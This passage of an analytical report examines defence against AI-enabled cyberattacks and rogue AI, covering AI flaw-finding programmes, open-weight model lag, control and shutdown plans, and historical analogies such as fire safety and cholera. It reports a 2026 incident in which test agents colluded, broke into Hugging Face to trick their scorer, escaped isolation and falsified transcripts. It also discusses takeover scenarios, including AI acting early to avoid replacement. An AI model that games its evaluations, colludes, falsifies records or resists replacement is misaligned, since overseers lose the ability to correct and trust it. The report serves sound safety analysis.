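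VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) questions the value of the findings. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counted only 217 findings publicly marked as fixed on Anthropic's ledger. Anthropic's own count is 629, which is higher because the ledger keeps most findings private until users have had time to update. VulnCheck's evidence about quality is stronger. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports, rejecting 19 and rating the other six low in severity. According to VulnCheck, these reports came through a newer Anthropic service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. The result is therefore weak evidence about the flaws that outside firms have confirmed, and it covers only one project. But it shows how much work unchecked reports can create for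 maintainers.

OpenAI's figures are larger and harder to interpret. By June its scanning tool had checked more than 30,000 codebases. Human reviewers had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and software had judged at least 500,000 more to be fixed. OpenAI didn't say how many of these were serious. It also began paying security researchers to help open-source maintainers, so that these volunteers would receive checked fixes instead of long lists of problems. The first five-day effort produced hundreds of issues to review and dozens of accepted patches.

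### How long does the head start last?

Restricted access helps defenders only until attackers can use a similar model. Companies can monitor and ban the users of a closed model, but they can't withdraw an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that the best open-weight models matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For models released during most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

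Suppose that a fix is ready as soon as the head start begins, and that defenders then repair half of the remaining systems every three months. After t months, the share still exposed is:

(1/2)^(t/3)

This gives about 40% after 4 months and 20% after 7. The three-month figure is an assumption for illustration, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Time to repair half of the remaining systems | Exposed after 4 months | Exposed after 7 months |
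|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 1% |
| 3 months | 40% | 20% |
| 6 months | 63% | 45% |

Actual patching speeds vary enormously. American federal agencies had three days to patch one flaw in November 2026 after attackers began using it, while the owner of an abandoned device may never patch it. If 10% of systems are never updated and defenders repair the rest at the three-month rate, the share still exposed rises to 46% after 4 months and 28% after 7. If all systems are eventually updated at that rate, but writing the patch takes the first two months, the shares are 63% and 31%.

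AI could shorten these delays by writing and testing patches. Canonical, which develops the Ubuntu operating system, already lets paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers have finished checking them. This shortens customers' exposure but increases the risk that an update breaks something.

The length of the head start is also uncertain. Mythos Preview reached its first users in April, so if the measured lag holds, an open-weight model would match it between August and November 2026. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study, found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July, remained well below the newest closed models. It still did better than earlier open-weight models, and its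 safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks, as The Decoder reported.

Attackers also don't have to wait for an open-weight model, because some will get past the safeguards on closed ones. When OpenAI tested Astra with requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, the model refused 91.5% of them, leaving other safeguards to catch the rest. A published patch can also alert attackers to the flaw it fixes. In November Google's security researchers reported an operation in which AI turned a new patch into a working attack without human help. If attackers need one day to do this, over 99% of systems will still be exposed at the three-month rate of repair, however far open-weight models lag behind.

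### An optimistic and a pessimistic reading

Optimists can point out that there are only so many flaws for defenders to find. In the model of flaw-finding described earlier, the defender has the advantage once both sides find most of the flaws, and some evidence suggests that different searchers now find the same ones. The developers of OpenSSH, software for logging in to computers remotely, have seen several cases in which a researcher independently found a flaw that an AI tool had already identified. Developers can also run the same AI tools on new code before releasing it. Anthropic hopes that defenders will end up with a permanent advantage.

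On the pessimistic reading, attackers and defenders must compete again with each new model to find flaws first. Mozilla's tenfold increase suggests that the older model had missed most of what Mythos Preview could find, and a later model may find still more. Defenders are also adding AI agents to their systems, which can be vulnerable themselves. Researchers at three universities retrained agents on more examples of attempts to hijack them, and in three of four tests the agents became easier to hijack.

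Large companies that own their code and can update their customers automatically are more likely to keep ahead of attackers than volunteers, small hospitals and organisations with old equipment. How much this gap adds to catastrophic risk depends on what an attacker could reach through the weaker group. Anthropic estimates that a major attack on most of its newer partners could affect more than 100 million people. Such an attack wouldn't necessarily kill anyone, but a long loss of power or water could kill many.

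If the optimists are right, the same amount of searching should eventually turn up fewer flaws. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,000 in September, over 1,400 in October and nearly 1,100 in November. Three months is too short to show a trend, and the counts also depend on how hard people are looking.

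## Can defence work against AI systems that act on their own?

Much of the case for defence still applies when an AI system escapes control without any human attacker. A system that sought control would need some means of getting it, such as breaking into computers, releasing a pathogen or persuading people to help. Patched software and clean indoor air obstruct the first two whatever the attacker's aims, so defenders can make progress without first working out what an AI system is trying to do.

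*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) argues that defenders don't need to outsmart a superintelligent system if they rely on physical and mathematical limits that it cannot get round. For example, robots could have hardware that stops them working unless they regularly receive cryptographic permission from equipment under human control. Power stations could have a physical shutdown that nobody can override through a network, and restarting them could require two people.

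The main objection to relying on defence is that an AI system far more capable than its opponents may find a way to attack that nobody has defended against. Gruetzemacher's method starts from an exhaustive list of the conditions people need to regain control, but experts can list only the conditions they think of. The Castle Bravo test showed that experts can overlook something important. Mathematical limits also protect only what they cover, so encryption doesn't help if an AI system persuades the person who holds the key to share it.

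Gruetzemacher answers that closing the reliable routes leaves only uncertain ones. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of persuading any one key-holder and needs two to restart a power station. It then has a 1% chance of succeeding at any one station, and about a 39% chance of succeeding at one or more of 50. But it would probably fail at nearly all of them, and anyone it approached could raise the alarm.

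This reasoning fails if an AI system needs to succeed only once. Suppose it has five routes to control, each with three independent layers of defence, and each layer stops 80% of attempts. An attack by one route then succeeds 0.8% of the time (0.2³), and a system that tries all five has about a 4% chance of succeeding at least once. If one route has only a single layer, that chance rises to about 23%, and extra protection on the other four cannot bring it below 20%. Defenders should therefore spend first on the weakest route, which may well now be biology.

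### Gradual takeover and sudden attack

A takeover could be slow. An AI system might pass its tests, hide its aims and become useful to businesses and governments, while gaining influence over money, factories and robots. It would strike only once people could no longer stop it. Defenders would have years to limit its access but would see no obvious sign that they needed to.

A sudden attack by an AI system could come during its development or soon afterwards. The system might be very good at hacking but poor at long-term strategy, and it would exploit existing weaknesses in power, finance or communications networks. A better strategist would probably wait, but a system might act early because its developers were about to replace it or because it overestimated its chances. Defences against such an attack have to be in place before anyone sees a threat, starting inside the laboratory.

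Defenders could combine three kinds of protection against AI systems that act on their own. They could strengthen particular targets, such as computer networks and power supplies. They could test AI systems before release and monitor them afterwards, including for signs that several systems are working together. And they could give officials better forecasts and crisis-management tools so they can decide quickly. If a logistics system passed its tests but then began copying itself onto other companies' computers, network monitors might detect the traffic, and officials might isolate the system in time. But the later protections have to work after the first has failed, and people have to act on what the monitors find.

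### Defenders have to obey the law

An AI system that works for law-abiding people has to stay within the law, while a hostile one could steal money, blackmail people or take over their computers. A private security company can protect its clients' systems but generally can't break into anyone else's. The police have wider powers, but they need evidence of a crime and have to stop at the border. An army or intelligence service can act abroad, at the risk of starting a war.

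The owner of a dangerous system may also refuse to switch it off because he thinks it is harmless or wants it to take over. Governments could relax the rules for defensive AI, but a system with permission to break into any computer would itself be dangerous. Buterin has the same worry about human protectors.

The law also helps defenders. They can raise money openly, hire people, and ask the authorities and other companies for help. An owner who cooperates can turn the system off. Nobody knows whether these advantages outweigh what an attacker gains by being free to break the law, but an incident in 2026 gives some evidence about both.

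### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test with fewer safeguards than OpenAI applies to its public products. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt studied the records on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

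Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. Greenblatt (2026) adds in a separate summary that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the METR investigation:

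| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices unauthorised messages and internet use by an agent |
| 8 July | Agents set up the message board they later use in the attack |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate activity on its own systems |
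| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

Hugging Face's defences worked fairly well. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI tools detected signs of an intrusion, and other AI tools analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The agents reached some internal datasets and credentials, but the company found no tampering with its public models.

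But the attack may have faded partly for other reasons. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and Wijk and his co-authors don't know why, so the outcome doesn't show that Hugging Face could have held off agents that kept going. Agents also continued to break into OpenAI's own systems until 19 July.

The company that saw the attack couldn't switch the agents off. OpenAI could, but it didn't know about the attack and took nine days from its start to make the connection. AISI did better in a smaller incident, in which agents took unauthorised actions on the internet in 10 of 122 test runs. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* reports that AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, then ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. AISI controlled the machines, so it didn't have to find out who owned the agents first.

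Hugging Face also found that AI models' safeguards can hinder defenders more than attackers. When it asked commercial models to analyse the attack, their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker. The company instead used an open-weight model on its own computers. Programmes that give approved defenders fuller access could solve this problem, but a victim would need approval before the attack.

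OpenAI concluded that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs. It also found that monitors it already used elsewhere were not running on the test. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors, which read agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI made this estimate after learning what to look for, so the monitors may be worse at detecting unfamiliar behaviour.

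Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive an alert of the highest severity are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At July's average rate, agents would exchange about 280 messages and files in that time. OpenAI eventually wants systems that shut down severe cases automatically.

METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that AI capabilities have advanced faster than the ability to detect a loss of control.

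A system trying to take over would probably be harder to detect than agents trying to pass a test. One of the METR investigators called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last, in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

### Can defenders trust their own AI?

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the records of the July attack because people could not have read them all in the time available. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues found that it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. They didn't catch it lying, but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

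The records were also open to doubt, because agents had deliberately falsified entries in more than 7% of the transcripts. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but a capable system trying to hide its actions would have reason to falsify records more carefully.

As with other layered defences, extra AI monitors add little protection if they all share a weakness. Three independent monitors that each catch 90% of harmful actions would together miss 0.1%. If there is a 5% chance that a shared flaw makes all of them useless, the expected share missed rises to about 5.1%, and even a hundred monitors of the same kind could not reduce it below 5%. Monitors from different developers might share fewer flaws, though similar training could still give them some in common.

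The problem gets worse when the defensive AI needs more freedom. One proposal is to build an AI system that hunts down and removes a rogue one. Gruetzemacher thinks the defensive system would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target. People would then have to trust it with powers similar to those that made the rogue system a ​threat.

Safety training can also have side effects. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes a case that OpenAI disclosed in November, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions.

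Defenders can use some defences designed by AI without having to trust the AI. Engineers can measure how well an AI-designed air filter removes particles, and in formal verification, a simple program can check a proof that an AI system wrote. Defenders have to trust AI much more when it makes quick judgements that people can't check, such as whether another system's behaviour is hostile.

### Securing the world as well as the system

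Even an AI system that reliably obeys its operators could discover dangerous technologies, and other people might then use them. Nielsen therefore regards loss of control as a special case of a larger danger, that AI will give people and machines access to destructive power that is hard to defend against. He compares making one AI system safe to making matches safe. Somebody can always make an ordinary match, so societies deal with fire mainly through building materials, fire codes and fire detection.

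Nielsen expects the same to happen with protections inside AI models. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences, excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from its training data. He thinks somebody could almost certainly undo this by training the model further. He cites a study in which a group led by Esvelt spent a few hundred dollars retraining an open language model to be much more helpful to somebody seeking a pandemic agent.

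He also thinks the market pays for the wrong kind of safety. Companies have good reason to make AI do what their customers want, but much less reason to pay for protection against what other people might do with the resulting knowledge. In his view, making AI more obedient also speeds up its adoption and the discovery of new dangers.

The comparison with matches has limits, because a well-designed AI system can refuse a dangerous request or report an attack. Defences outside the AI systems themselves will also increasingly depend on AI. If the AI systems that run a power grid act against their operators, stronger buildings won't help much. Nielsen accepts that technical work on individual systems is still necessary, but wants it to serve the larger aim of securing the world.

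The July attack offers evidence for both sides. OpenAI found that the setup and instructions it uses for its public products can make a model more than a hundred times less likely to compromise computer systems during the same test. But OpenAI hadn't used them in that test, and a group that wanted a more powerful attacker could leave them out on purpose. Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when there are many agents. If 1% of 20,000 agents would otherwise misbehave, 2 would still do so instead of 200, and in July a single agent started the main message board that about 1,200 agents used.

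### Response and recovery

Gruetzemacher counts an incident as a loss of control only if regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The July attack doesn't clearly meet this definition, because OpenAI stopped the agents. But the computer scientist Stuart Russell counts it as a "significant loss of control" event, Hindustan Times reports.

When recovery is possible, Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidents from deliberate resistance. In an accident, many AI systems might react to one another too quickly for people to intervene, as trading programs can in a stock market crash. He recommends automatic circuit-breakers for this, like those that halt trading or shut down a nuclear reactor. An AI system that deliberately resists can adapt to each response, so people would have to apply stronger measures step by step and keep them in place until they had verified that the danger was over.

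He groups the measures by how much they disrupt:

- Class 0 measures affect no more than a single data centre.
- Class 1 measures include shutting down networks or many data centres.
- Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure, including power and industry, over wide areas.

A Class 2 shutdown could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would reserve it for cases where humanity was about to lose power permanently. More generally, he wants the harm a measure causes to be roughly proportional to the harm that justifies it. This rule is hard to apply because leaders would have to estimate both harms during the crisis.

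Containing a system doesn't remove it. If copies remained on other machines when people restored the networks, the system could start again with what it had learned from its first attempt. The surest remedy would be to replace the affected computers and networks or keep them disconnected, but this could be enormously expensive. Meanwhile, people would need to restore essential services and keep legitimate governments working.

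Stored food, backup power and secure supplies of medicine would make a shutdown less deadly. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders would then be more willing to order one, which might deter an AI system from attempting a takeover. The deterrent would be weaker against a system that expected its developers to replace it soon anyway, because it would have less to lose.

Gruetzemacher offers no response plan for scenarios in which people can't regain control. People might survive, but they would permanently lose the power to decide their own future. The only remedy is to act beforehand, so that the same event would be extremely damaging but not irreversible. The hardware permissions for robots and physical shutdowns for power stations are meant to do this. They may be less useful if people become so dependent on AI that they can no longer manage without it or agree to switch it off.

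Governments have started with more ordinary preparations. In October 2026 three American agencies published ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents with rogue agents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). The guide mostly brings together existing methods, according to a Russian news report, *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026). Its practices include finding the root cause of an incident as well as fixing the flaw, and notifying everyone affected. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guide leaves victims dangerously exposed.

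Gruetzemacher's plan leaves out how people would detect and verify a loss of control, although late detection was one of the main failures in July. It also barely covers international coordination, a gap he calls one of the plan's most significant limitations. If an AI system were running in several countries, no government could shut it down alone without interfering with computers in other countries.

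## What do past successes of defence show?

Nobody has yet built most of the defences described so far on the scale a catastrophe would require. Their supporters therefore point to older dangers that societies brought under control without banning the activities that caused them. The usual examples are fire, cholera, air crashes and the interception of messages.

### Fire

Nielsen, who argues that societies manage fire without making matches safe, writes that the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety as of 2014, but his source doesn't quite support this. *Total Cost of Fire in the United States* (Zhuang, Payyappalli and colleagues, 2017) puts the total cost of fires in buildings at $328.5 billion, which includes $55.4 billion in losses, such as deaths and damaged property. The other $273.1 billion is for protection, but $46.9 billion of that was never spent.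 It is an estimate of what it would cost to replace volunteer firefighters with professionals. Without it, spending on protection was about $226 billion, or 1.3% of GDP.

These numbers are rough. About $102 billion of the spending, on items such as maintenance and products that meet fire standards, comes from scaling up one researcher's estimates for 1993. *The Total Cost of Fire in the United States* (Hall, 2014) valued the volunteers at $139.8 billion for 2011, three times the later figure, and called most of the supporting analysis "soft". Nielsen's broader point still holds, since a rich country spends more than 1% of its income protecting against a single hazard. Local fire departments account for only about 15% of the $273.1 billion. Most of the money comes from people who construct or maintain buildings or buy products that must meet fire standards.

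American cities took about half a century to bring large fires under control. The Chicago fire of 1871 destroyed more than 2,000 acres and left a third of the residents homeless. Boston burned in 1872, Seattle in 1889, Baltimore in 1904 and San Francisco in 1906. Losses tapered off only after 1920, according to *The Problem of Fire and the American City*. Part of the problem was that only some buildings were protected. When fire struck Chicago again in July 1874, most of the buildings in its path lacked thick walls. The Architecture Professor's *The Chicago Fire of July 14, 1874* (2020) recounts that the fire stopped only at new buildings with thicker walls.

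The International Fire and Safety Journal's *City fires cut in half through decades of improved safety measures* reports that civilian fire deaths fell from 28.6 per million Americans in 1980 to about 11 in 2023. However, the National Safety Council's *Fire-related Fatalities and Injuries* shows that deaths per thousand reported home fires rose from 7.1 in 1980 to 8.9 in 2024. The improvement therefore seems to come from fewer fires, although alarms may also help people put out small fires that they never report. Americans also smoke less now, so fire protection doesn't explain the whole decline. The gains also have to be maintained, because the number of deaths in 2024 was 37% above its 2012 low.

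Zhuang and colleagues also report that the total cost of fire fell from 7.6% of GDP in 1980 to 1.9% in 2014. They seem to have divided 1980 costs in 2014 dollars by GDP in 1980 dollars. If both are in the same dollars, the 1980 share is about 2.6%, so the share fell by roughly a quarter rather than three-quarters. FMLink's *NFPA* (2014) reports a similar decline of about a third between 1980 and 2011.

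Unlike an engineered pathogen or a hostile AI system, fire doesn't target the building with the weakest protection. Most fires also stay local, and fires happen often enough for engineers to learn which measures work.

### Water and sewers

Buterin writes in *My techno-optimism* that the biodefence fund Balvi took inspiration from the engineers who defeated cholera in the nineteenth century. Cholera reached Britain in 1831 and killed thousands of Londoners in each of several epidemics. Parliament approved a new sewer system only in 1858, after a hot summer made the smell of the Thames unbearable inside the Houses of Parliament. The sewers were funded by loans, which Londoners repaid through a property tax. The last major epidemic, in 1866, hit mainly the East End, where the new sewers were not yet complete and a water company had supplied contaminated water.

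Many of the reformers thought foul air caused cholera. Their sewers still reduced the disease by keeping sewage out of the drinking water. This is a reason for optimism about air filters and other defences that don't depend on identifying the pathogen.

The cholera epidemic of 1892 allows an unusually clear comparison between Hamburg, which did not filter its water, and neighbouring Altona, which filtered its water through sand. Both cities drew from the Elbe, and Altona did so downstream of Hamburg's sewage. Cholera killed more than 8,000 people in Hamburg and a far smaller share of the population in Altona.

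The effect on deaths from all causes is harder to measure. Cutler and Miller, in *The Role of Public Health Improvements in Health Advances*, studied large American cities in the early twentieth century and credited clean water with nearly half of the fall in mortality. They estimated that each dollar spent returned more than $23 to society. Anderson, Charles and Rees (2019), in *Public Health Efforts and the Decline in Urban Mortality*, reanalysed the data and disagreed. In a later summary, they report that 79 of the 410 counts of infant deaths contained copying errors, and that correcting these cuts the estimated effect of filtration on infant mortality by two-thirds. They suspect that better nutrition and living conditions mattered more, but call this an educated guess.

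Cutler and Miller (2022), in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts*, accepted the corrections and still attributed 38% of the total decline to filtration, down from 43% originally. They also found a smaller effect on infants than before. The dispute is about how much of a general improvement came from water, not whether clean water stops cholera. But it means that the return of 23 to 1 is not settled, and other defences may not achieve the same return.

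A city can clean everyone's water at the waterworks, but air has no such central point, so air cleaning has to be installed building by building. An attacker faced with clean air could also choose a pathogen that spreads in some other way, whereas cholera could not change how it spread when cities cleaned their water.

### Aviation

The de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, entered service in 1952. After several broke up in flight, the manufacturer strengthened the pressurised cabin and its openings to reduce metal fatigue. Nielsen uses the Comet to show how quickly an industry can respond when its product kills customers. He also says that airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of about 50 in 50 years, which means the rate halved roughly every nine years.

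Both the market and governments have made flying safer. Nielsen credits the market, citing the billions of dollars Boeing lost over its 737 MAX. But governments certify aircraft, license pilots and investigate crashes, and they publish the findings so that every airline can learn from one airline's accident. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX in 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people.

The deputy head of safety at a major airline told Nielsen that the only change he would make, given a free hand, was to turn the seats to face backwards. This would be very slightly safer, but passengers hate it. Nielsen takes the answer to illustrate how strongly the market already demands safety. That demand has a limit, though, since airlines don't supply safety that their customers dislike.

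An air crash kills hundreds of people at most and leaves wreckage that investigators can examine. They can then test a fix before aircraft of that type fly again. A pandemic or an AI system that had escaped control might not leave people time to do either.

### Encryption

Encryption has always had intelligent opponents, including the world's richest spy agencies, so of these cases it is the most similar to defence against a human attacker or a hostile AI system.

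In public-key encryption, each person has a public key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and a private key, which opens it. In the best-known version, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and the private key is derived from those primes. Multiplying 61 by 53 to get 3,233 is easier than finding the two primes from 3,233. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows how to find them from their product on an ordinary computer fast enough to be useful.

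The two sides usually use this method to agree on a shorter secret key, then encrypt the message with that key. A key of 128 binary digits has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that tried a trillion of them every second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. Adding one more digit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for the defender, and few other defences favour the defender this much.

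Researchers published the idea of public-key encryption in 1976, but it took about 40 years for encryption to protect half of the web pages people loaded. The American government slowed its spread by restricting exports of strong encryption until about 2000. The cost of the necessary certificates also discouraged website owners until 2015, when Let's Encrypt, a non-profit funded by companies and charities, began issuing them for free.

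Buterin points to cryptocurrency as a test of modern computer security. Anyone who could break into users' wallets could anonymously steal hundreds of billions of dollars, yet most of the money has stayed safe for more than a decade. He admits that thieves take more than he would like. They have generally stolen keys or exploited faulty software rather than broken the underlying cryptography.

The designers of encryption could choose a mathematical problem that suits the defender, but doctors have to protect the human body as it is. Even in computing, the defender's advantage is less certain than it looks, because nobody has proved that the problem behind the best-known form of encryption is hard, and quantum computers would make it easy.

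The four cases compare as follows:

| Hazard | Main defence | Time taken | Who paid | Result | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City fires | Resistant buildings, alarms, fire brigades | About 50 years in the United States | Building owners, buyers of products, local taxpayers, volunteers | Few great city fires after 1920; death rate down by about 60% since 1980 | Fire doesn't seek out weak points |
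| Cholera | Sewers and filtered water | About 35 years in London | Property taxpayers | No major London epidemic after 1866 | One waterworks protects a whole district |
| Air crashes | Better design, inspection, crash investigation | Gradual, over more than 50 years | Passengers, manufacturers, taxpayers | Deaths per passenger down about 50-fold | Each crash is limited and leaves evidence |
| Interception of messages | Public-key encryption | About 40 years to reach half of web pages | Research funders, technology companies, donors | Even major governments probably can't read well-encrypted messages | Designers could choose a problem that favours them |

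All four defences took decades, even though in three of the cases the hazard itself was not trying to defeat them.

### Mountains, seas and castles

Buterin uses an analogy with terrain to argue that easy defence protects free societies, which is a point about politics more than safety. He contrasts Switzerland with the open Eurasian steppe and cites the hill peoples of Zomia, in upland South-East Asia, who long stayed outside the control of lowland states. He also cites island states, which are easy to trade with and hard to invade.

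There are many counterexamples to the link between defensible terrain and self-government. Tyrol is as mountainous as Switzerland, but the Habsburgs ruled it for centuries. The Incas built a highly centralised empire in the Andes. The sea protected Japan from invasion while the Tokugawa shoguns kept strict control over its people. Denmark became a stable democracy on flat land, and the Cossacks governed themselves on the steppe.

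There are also other explanations for Buterin's cases. French armies conquered Switzerland in 1798 despite its mountains, and the great powers agreed to respect its neutrality in 1815 partly because it suited them. Buterin gives some of the credit to Swiss political strategy. The political scientist James C. Scott, whose book Buterin cites, argues that many people in Zomia had moved uphill to escape taxes, forced labour and conscription. If so, the mountains attracted people who already wanted to avoid the state. Scott also thinks that this refuge largely disappeared after the Second World War, once roads and aircraft let governments reach the hills.

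Medieval castles are a harder case for the analogy. Buterin raises it himself in *d/acc*, saying he wants defence like Switzerland's, not like that of feudal lords. A castle made defence easy, but the lord controlled it, and the villagers who sheltered in it had to obey him. Easy defence therefore helps whoever controls the means of defence. Free encryption software protects anyone who installs it, whereas an AI system that guards a whole country's networks would give its operator something like a lord's power.

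Nielsen considers surveillance important to fire safety, biosafety, nuclear safety and aviation safety, but he has a similar worry that it gives the people who watch power over the people they watch. He wants the technology itself to limit that power, as encrypted screening of DNA orders does, rather than relying on a trusted authority that might abuse it. He doesn't think anyone yet knows how to do this in general.

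### When do markets supply safety?

According to Nielsen, markets supply safety well when the customer suffers the harm immediately and can see where it came from, so a toaster that electrocutes people soon stops selling. He sees the same incentive in AI. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay, which quickly learned racist abuse from its users, and he thinks this public failure encouraged OpenAI and Anthropic to develop training methods that suppress such output.

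Markets handle harm badly when it takes years to appear, as with asbestos and cigarettes, or when it falls on other people, as with air pollution. Fire is partly a harm of the second kind, because a cheap wooden building endangers the whole street. Nielsen expects much of the harm from very advanced AI to be both delayed and borne by others. He suspects that a company that builds a model for designing therapies will take credit for the drugs but not responsibility for a weapon that somebody else makes with the same know-how.

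Suppose a company could spend $10 million on a safeguard that prevents $100 million of expected harm. If the company and its customers would bear only 5% of the harm, the safeguard is worth $5 million to them, so a company that cares only about profit won't buy it. Society loses $90 million as a result.

In the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh explains why governments also spend too little on preventing human extinction. Future generations have the most to lose, but they can't vote, sue or buy insurance. And voters can see a government respond to a disaster, but they can't see a disaster it prevented.

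Leigh cites the economist Charles Jones, who calculated how much it would be worth spending to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Jones starts from what people pay to reduce small risks to their own lives. In some versions of his model, spending 1% of GDP a year is justified even if future generations are given no weight, and in his main version spending more than 8% is justified. American spending on fire protection is near the bottom of that range. The results depend on how likely AI is to cause extinction and how much the spending would reduce that risk, and nobody can estimate either with much confidence.

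### Codes, liability, insurance and funding

Building codes deal with harm to neighbours directly, by making everyone who builds pay for a minimum level of protection. But they take effect slowly, since they mainly affect new buildings. They also depend on somebody knowing which precautions work, and for AI that knowledge is still limited.

Liability lets companies choose their own precautions but makes them pay for the harm they cause. Buterin would first hold the users of an AI system liable, because they decide what it does. Many users couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe, so he would extend liability to the companies that develop AI or offer it as a service. His most unusual proposal is to hold liable the owners of any equipment that an AI system takes over while causing catastrophic harm. A laboratory or data centre would then have a strong reason to secure its machines, whichever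 AI system might attack them.

Liability might work well for a large cloud company, but a small hospital with old computers may not be able to afford better protection, even under threat of a lawsuit. Buterin also warns against imposing liability everywhere, and concedes that it doesn't restrain armed forces or other bodies that are above the law.

A deeper problem is that nobody can pay out more than they own. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the company can lose at most $1 billion, so its expected loss is only $1 million a year, and it has a thousandth of the incentive it should have to be careful.

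Insurance could help with this if insurers charged careful companies less, but fire insurance has a mixed record. Insurers collectively gained from safer cities, and Barr (2018), drawing on the historian Sara Wermiel, counts them among the groups that drove the search for fireproof buildings. But according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, insurance rates in 1904 typically did not reward owners for fire-resistant construction. The bank quotes a zoologist who complained in 1916 that owners found it easier to buy insurance than to prevent fires.

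Insurers can also withdraw, as they did from Chicago after the fire of 1874. They cope well with many small, separate losses. By Leigh's figure, about one house in 300 catches fire each year. If each fire destroyed a house worth $300,000, an insurer of 300 houses would lose about $300,000 a year, and a premium of $1,000 per house would cover it. If all 300 houses burned together once in 300 years, the average loss would be the same, but the insurer would need $90 million at once. A pandemic or an attack on widely used software resembles the second case. Insurers also have no long record of such events from which to calculate a premium.

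Protection that benefits everyone therefore depends on public money and philanthropy. In 1974 the US Congress passed a law that paid for fire research, training and education. The National Fire Protection Association's *The Act that Transformed Fire Safety* (2025) credits the law with helping to turn the United States from one of the worst rich countries for fire into arguably the safest. That judgement is generous, given that Hall described American fire deaths per head in 2014 as still among the highest in the industrial world.

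Recent funding for defence against the newer hazards is small by comparison. In 2026 Anthropic committed $100 million in credits to Project Glasswing, about 0.04% of what Americans spend on fire protection in a year. In 2025 the American government cancelled vaccine contracts worth $500 million.

Buterin wants to fund defences without letting a government or a few rich donors choose the projects. One method he has helped develop, quadratic funding, adds money from a central pool to small donations. If people give a project amounts c₁, c₂ and so on, the project receives:

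(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

Under the formula, a project receives $10,000 if a hundred people each give $1, but only $100 if one person gives $100. In practice the organisers scale the payments down to fit the pool. The formula rewards wide support, but Buterin acknowledges the criticism that it becomes a popularity contest. Projects that nobody notices get little, including the small pieces of software that many others depend on.

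Buterin's newer proposal, deep funding, asks jurors only to compare two projects at a time. AI models then extend these judgements to thousands of other comparisons, and the organisers favour the models that agree best with the jury. Buterin chose comparisons because people are bad at judging overall value. In one study, people offered roughly $80 to save birds whether it was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 of them. The method might find neglected software, but somebody still has to provide the money.

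### Do people learn only from disasters?

Many fire safety reforms followed disasters. In 1903 a fire at the Iroquois Theatre in Chicago killed 602 people in a building its owners had advertised as fireproof. Rules on enclosed stairwells and unlocked exits followed, according to UC Merced (2023). New York State tightened its factory safety laws after a fire at the Triangle garment factory killed 146 people in 1911. Americans did little about fire in their cities until repeated great fires had nearly ruined the insurance industry, according to the trade publication FireRescue1. London's sewers and the changes to the Comet also came after many deaths.

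A society can learn this way only if it survives each lesson. If it needs n disasters before it builds an adequate defence, and each has a probability q of being too large to recover from, its chance of getting through them all is:

(1 − q)ⁿ

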